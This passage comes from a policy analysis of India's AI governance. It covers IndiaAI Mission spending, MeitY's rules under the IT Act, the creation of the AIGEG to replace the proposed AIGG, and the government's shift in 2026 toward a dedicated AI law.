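By the end of December 2025, more than a third of the Mission's five years had passed, but MeitY had spent less than 3% of the total budget. The ministry told the committee that the early work was setting up institutions, consulting and writing guidelines, and that spending had since picked up. Menon (2026), in *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis*, found that the Mission had used less than half its original budget every year, even assuming it spent the whole revised budget for 2025-26.

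Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) puts the computing subsidy "disbursed" at over Rs 1,100 crore, about four times the Mission's total spending to December. That figure probably includes subsidies that MeitY had awarded but not yet paid. Takshashila also found that over 85% of the subsidy went towards Indian generative AI models from developers such as Sarvam and BharatGen.

MeitY chooses which developers to support but depends on the finance ministry for the money. The finance ministry cut the Mission's 2025-26 budget by 60% partway through the year, after low spending in the first two quarters. The 2026-27 budget gave MeitY half of what it had requested. ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026) reported the parliamentary committee's concern that MeitY "has not been able to convince" the finance ministry to provide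 enough money for its work as a whole. The finance ministry's caution about the Mission was understandable, given how little of the AI money MeitY had used.

The Mission has done better against its other targets. It passed its goal of 10,000 GPUs well before 2026, probably because private companies supply the chips and the government did not have to buy them first. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that by August 2026 MeitY had picked 20 proposals for Indian models, the top of its target range of 15 to 20, and approved subsidised computing for 237 projects. Both figures count work that MeitY agreed to support rather than finished models. The government had also ordered a 1.1-exaflop AI system. If both figures use the same measure, that is about 11 times the minimum capacity NITI Aayog had proposed for AIRAWAT.

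## Making rules and coordinating ministries

MeitY had to compete for the national AI programme, but it already had the power to make binding rules for online platforms under the Information Technology Act. The government took longer to decide who would coordinate other ministries on AI. The PSA led the early work, and as late as January 2026 the PSA's office expected the PSA to chair the coordinating body.

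### Rules under the Information Technology Act

MeitY's main power over internet companies comes from Section 79 of the Act. This section protects intermediaries (services that store or transmit other people's content) from liability for what their users post. To keep this protection, a platform must follow the due diligence rules that MeitY writes. If it ignores them, people harmed by an unlawful post may be able to sue the platform as well as the user.

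MeitY tried to apply this leverage to AI models in an advisory of 1 March 2024, which told platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering Indian users models that were unreliable or still being tested. The legal basis was weak, because MeitY can use an advisory only to remind companies of existing duties, and the Act has no licensing system for AI models. On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission requirement and asked platforms to label such models as possibly unreliable.

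The 2026 rules on AI-generated content have a firmer basis because MeitY amended the binding rules themselves. Nadkarni explains in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column for the privacy association IAPP, that platforms must now detect and label "synthetically generated information" and restrict harmful examples of it. By late April MeitY had proposed that labels on videos be "continuous and clearly visible" throughout, whereas the February rules required only that they be "prominently visible". The Editors Guild of India and other press bodies demanded the "unconditional withdrawal" of the draft amendments, which they saw as a threat to press freedom.

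The *India AI Governance Guidelines* recommended that a new coordinating group review the rules on identifying AI-generated content and advise MeitY on any further legal measures. MeitY issued the labelling rules without waiting for other ministries, two months before any such group existed. The guidelines had also called for immediate action on deepfakes, so acting quickly was defensible.

It is less clear how far the Act applies to chatbot companies. The drafting committee noted that the definition of an intermediary is broad enough to include cyber cafes, but that Section 79's protection seems not to cover many systems that generate or modify content. In the parliamentary session of July and August 2026, an MP, Manish Tewari, asked whether chatbots count as intermediaries. According to Nadkarni (2026), the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, replied that it depends on the service, what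 the AI system does and the relevant provisions. If Section 79 does not protect a chatbot company, MeitY cannot threaten to remove that protection, but the company might be directly liable for what its chatbot writes.

MeitY has also used Section 79 to hold up a non-AI product. In mid-2026 it gave WhatsApp three days to explain why a planned usernames feature should not lead to regulatory action, and asked the company to delay the Indian launch. Nadkarni reported questions about whether the ministry was turning Section 79 into a pre-launch approval process for products. The ministry had attempted something similar with AI models in March 2024.

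Other regulators make their own AI rules. In early June 2026 the Reserve Bank of India gave banks until the end of the month to submit board-approved assessments of gaps in their defences against cyber risks from the most advanced AI. On 24 June it published draft guidance on managing the risks of AI and other models, including models that banks buy from outside firms (Nadkarni, 2026).

### From the PSA's group to the guidelines

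In 2023 the government set up a high-level advisory group on AI, chaired by the PSA. The group then formed a sub-committee on AI governance. Its members included Ravindran and Debjani Ghosh, who was a fellow at NITI Aayog by 2025. MeitY published the sub-committee's draft report in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, companies, universities and individuals.

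Ravindran and Ghosh also served on the committee that revised the draft. The PSA had started the work, but MeitY appointed this committee in July 2025 to finish it. Ajay Kumar Sood, the PSA, and S. Krishnan, MeitY's secretary, unveiled the guidelines together on 5 November 2025, according to PIB's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025).

The drafting committee wanted a "small, permanent and effective inter-agency body", the AI Governance Group (AIGG), to coordinate AI policy, arguing that AI cuts across sectors and that regulators have limited capacity. It suggested the PSA as chair without explaining why, and described its list of the group's members as illustrative. MeitY would also set up a Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) to brief the group on new AI capabilities, risks, gaps in the law and developments abroad.

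The PSA's office repeated the plan in a white paper on 23 January 2026. According to Public TV (2026), the office expected the PSA to chair the AIGG, which would address "the current fragmentation in governance and operational processes". The TPEC would be part of MeitY. Most of the paper covered a "techno-legal" approach, which means building legal requirements into the design of AI systems. For instance, a system for sharing personal data could release a person's record only after receiving a digital token showing that they had consented. Bansal (2026) wrote that the office preferred such controls, backed by existing laws, to a separate AI act.

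### The group that MeitY created

Less than three months later, MeitY set up a different body. *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), MeitY's two-page memorandum of 13 April, made the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, chair and the PSA an ordinary member.

| | AIGG, as the guidelines proposed it | AIGEG, as MeitY created it |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | PSA | IT minister |
| Vice-chair | None | Junior IT minister |
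| Convener | None named | MeitY's secretary |
| Ministries and departments | MeitY, Home Affairs, External Affairs, Science and Technology, Telecommunications | MeitY, Economic Affairs, Science and Technology, Telecommunications |
| Regulators | Telecom, competition and data protection regulators, and sectoral bodies such as the Reserve Bank | None |
| Advisers | NITI Aayog, PSA's office | NITI Aayog's chief executive, PSA, Chief Economic Adviser |
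| National security | No separate member | National Security Council Secretariat |
| Tasks | Six, on policy and governance | The same six, plus three on deployment and jobs |

MeitY copied the first six tasks almost word for word from the guidelines. They include coordinating policy across ministries and regulators, studying risks and gaps in the law, and developing India's position on AI governance. The three new tasks explain the word "Economic" in the group's name. The AIGEG must draw up a ten-year roadmap for using AI that covers which jobs AI will affect and where. It must also assess effects on workers in advance and make plans that take account of India's many informal workers.

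The third new task is to sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer". The group is to consider whether the data, skills and laws are ready, and whether the labour market could adjust. It might therefore defer an effective AI system for call centres if the workers it replaced would have few other jobs to go to.

These tasks seem to come from the Economic Survey, the finance ministry's annual review. KNN India reported that the survey called for a coordinating authority to balance rapid AI adoption against labour-market realities and social stability. The survey's AI chapter, *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, also argued for several sector-specific approaches "under a single vision". The Chief Economic Adviser's office prepares the survey, so it made sense to add the adviser and the Department of Economic Affairs, but it is odd that the labour ministry has no seat.

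The National Security Council Secretariat may partly make up for the home ministry's absence. The external affairs ministry's absence is harder to explain, because the group still has to develop India's position on AI governance and the guidelines had made that ministry responsible for AI diplomacy.

The regulators are the largest omission from the group, and Nadkarni wrote that their absence had prompted public discussion. IndiaAI, the government's AI portal, says the new arrangement lets regulators "retain their domain-specific roles". This has some merit, since a central bank that took its AI policy from a committee under a minister would be less independent. But the group is supposed to coordinate policy across regulators, and they are not members. Some of that coordination is happening elsewhere. In June, Swaminathan Janakiraman, a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank, said the government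 was dealing with the most advanced models at the bank and in a separate forum of regulators.

### The group's authority

The memorandum states that the IT minister had approved it, so Vaishnaw approved the order that made him chair. Ministers routinely and properly approve their own ministries' orders, but such an order gives the group a weaker basis than cyber security coordination has, which the President assigned through the Allocation of Business Rules.

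The official statement in Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw* calls the AIGEG the "apex inter-ministerial body" for AI governance. But the memorandum does not give the group power to overrule another ministry or issue binding guidelines. If the health ministry refused to follow the group's advice on diagnostic software, Vaishnaw would have to persuade the health minister or take the matter to the Cabinet.

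MeitY nevertheless strongly influences the group's work. It supplies three of the ten members, and its secretary convenes the group and chairs the TPEC, which advises the group. The TPEC's members include Ravindran, Rajat Moona, the director of IIT Gandhinagar, and three industry associations: Nasscom (software), the Data Security Council of India and MAIT (hardware). Some of the companies these associations represent will have to follow rules that the committee helps shape.

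### A minister or a neutral chair

The government does not appear to have given a reason for replacing the PSA as chair. *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy* (2026), on the government information site Vikaspedia, presents the group as giving "formal effect" to the guidelines' recommendations, and IndiaAI's account is similar. Neither mentions that the guidelines had suggested a different chair. The guidelines and the April announcements contain no argument for either kind of chair, though a reasonable case can be made for both.

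As a minister, Vaishnaw can take a dispute to the Cabinet, order MeitY to carry out a decision and answer for it in Parliament, none of which the PSA can do as an adviser. IndiaAI says the group will bring "faster coordination, clearer decision-making", which a minister can deliver more easily. The committee the PSA chaired in 2019 is a discouraging precedent, because more than four years passed before the Cabinet approved an AI mission.

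The case for a neutral chair is that MeitY has its own interests. It runs the IndiaAI Mission, writes the rules for platforms and is responsible for promoting AI. The AIGEG's tasks include overseeing national initiatives on AI governance, several of which belong to MeitY. If the Chief Economic Adviser wanted to defer a use of AI that the Mission had already funded, the minister responsible for the Mission would be chairing the discussion. The PSA had no such stake when chairing the 2019 committee.

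A minister is probably better at getting ministries to act, while a neutral chair is probably better at settling disputes that involve MeitY. The Cabinet Secretary, India's most senior civil servant, might have offered some of each advantage, although there is no sign that anyone considered this option.

### What the group has done

Two weeks after MeitY created the AIGEG, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) cited senior officials as saying the body would push for a single legal framework covering every company that offers AI tools in India, including the developers of language models. It would also steer most funding into a few uses of AI in healthcare, agriculture and education, and look for measurable results within 12 to 18 months. Consultations would identify the jobs most at risk so that the government could plan retraining.

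These were plans, and the officials were unnamed. By early December 2026 there was apparently no public report that the group had met, and no published roadmap or list of uses to deploy, pilot or defer. It may have met privately, as government committees often do. In July Krishnan said that after the India AI Impact Summit in February, ministries had sent in about 762 suggestions for using AI. These would be useful in drawing up such a list, but Nadkarni's report of his remarks does not connect them with the AIGEG.

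### The turn towards an AI law

The 2025 guidelines advised against a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". Aryan quoted Krishnan as saying at the launch that regulation was "not the priority today", but that the government would act if needed. On 19 December 2025 the government told the upper house of Parliament that existing laws and sectoral regulators could handle AI for now.

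The position changed within six months:

- **11 June 2026:** Vaishnaw told the Press Trust of India that the country needed a new AI law, because AI had changed so much since Parliament passed the Information Technology Act in 2000.
- **Early July:** Krishnan said India might need dedicated legislation as the risks evolved, according to Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*. On 9 July he said the government would consult interested groups and begin drafting.
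- **8 October:** Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) described it as the foundation of a "techno-legal regulatory framework".
- **23 October:** Vaishnaw said the risks of AI now warranted a law, and that the paper would come in the following weeks, as reported in EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).
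- **6 December:** The paper had still not appeared. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported MeitY's explanation.

This was partly a change of timing, since the guidelines' action plan had left new laws for emerging risks to the long term and Vaishnaw was asking for one seven months after the launch. The substance may change more than the timing. The drafting committee wanted India to regulate uses of AI through each sector's regulator and to leave the underlying technology alone. In April, officials described to Aryan a legal framework for companies that develop language models, which would abandon that approach.

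The government has said little so far about what the law would require. Vaishnaw said on 8 October that the paper would focus on safety, deepfakes and skills, and that industry would have to take the main responsibility for dealing with AI's risks. He also said legislation alone would not be enough. Nadkarni suggested in July that the new provisions might become part of a planned overhaul of the Information Technology Act instead of a separate act.

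MeitY's explanation for the delay is plausible but incomplete. Hindustan Times linked the delay to global concerns about AI and encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. A government about to consult on AI safety might well want to rethink its paper after that. But the paper had been due by about 8 November, four weeks before the statement, so the statement cannot explain most of the delay.

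MeitY is leading the work on the law. Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) quotes Vaishnaw as saying he would "request the department" to produce the paper, and Krishnan announced the drafting. Neither man appears to have mentioned a role for NITI Aayog or the PSA. Vaishnaw's call for a "techno-legal solution" is weak evidence of the PSA's influence because, although it echoes the PSA's white paper, the phrase was already in the guidelines.

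NITI Aayog's chief executive and the PSA can contribute formally because both sit on the AIGEG, whose tasks include studying the need for legal amendments. They could comment on a draft there if MeitY's secretary puts it on the agenda. The Cabinet would then have to approve any bill before the government took it to Parliament.
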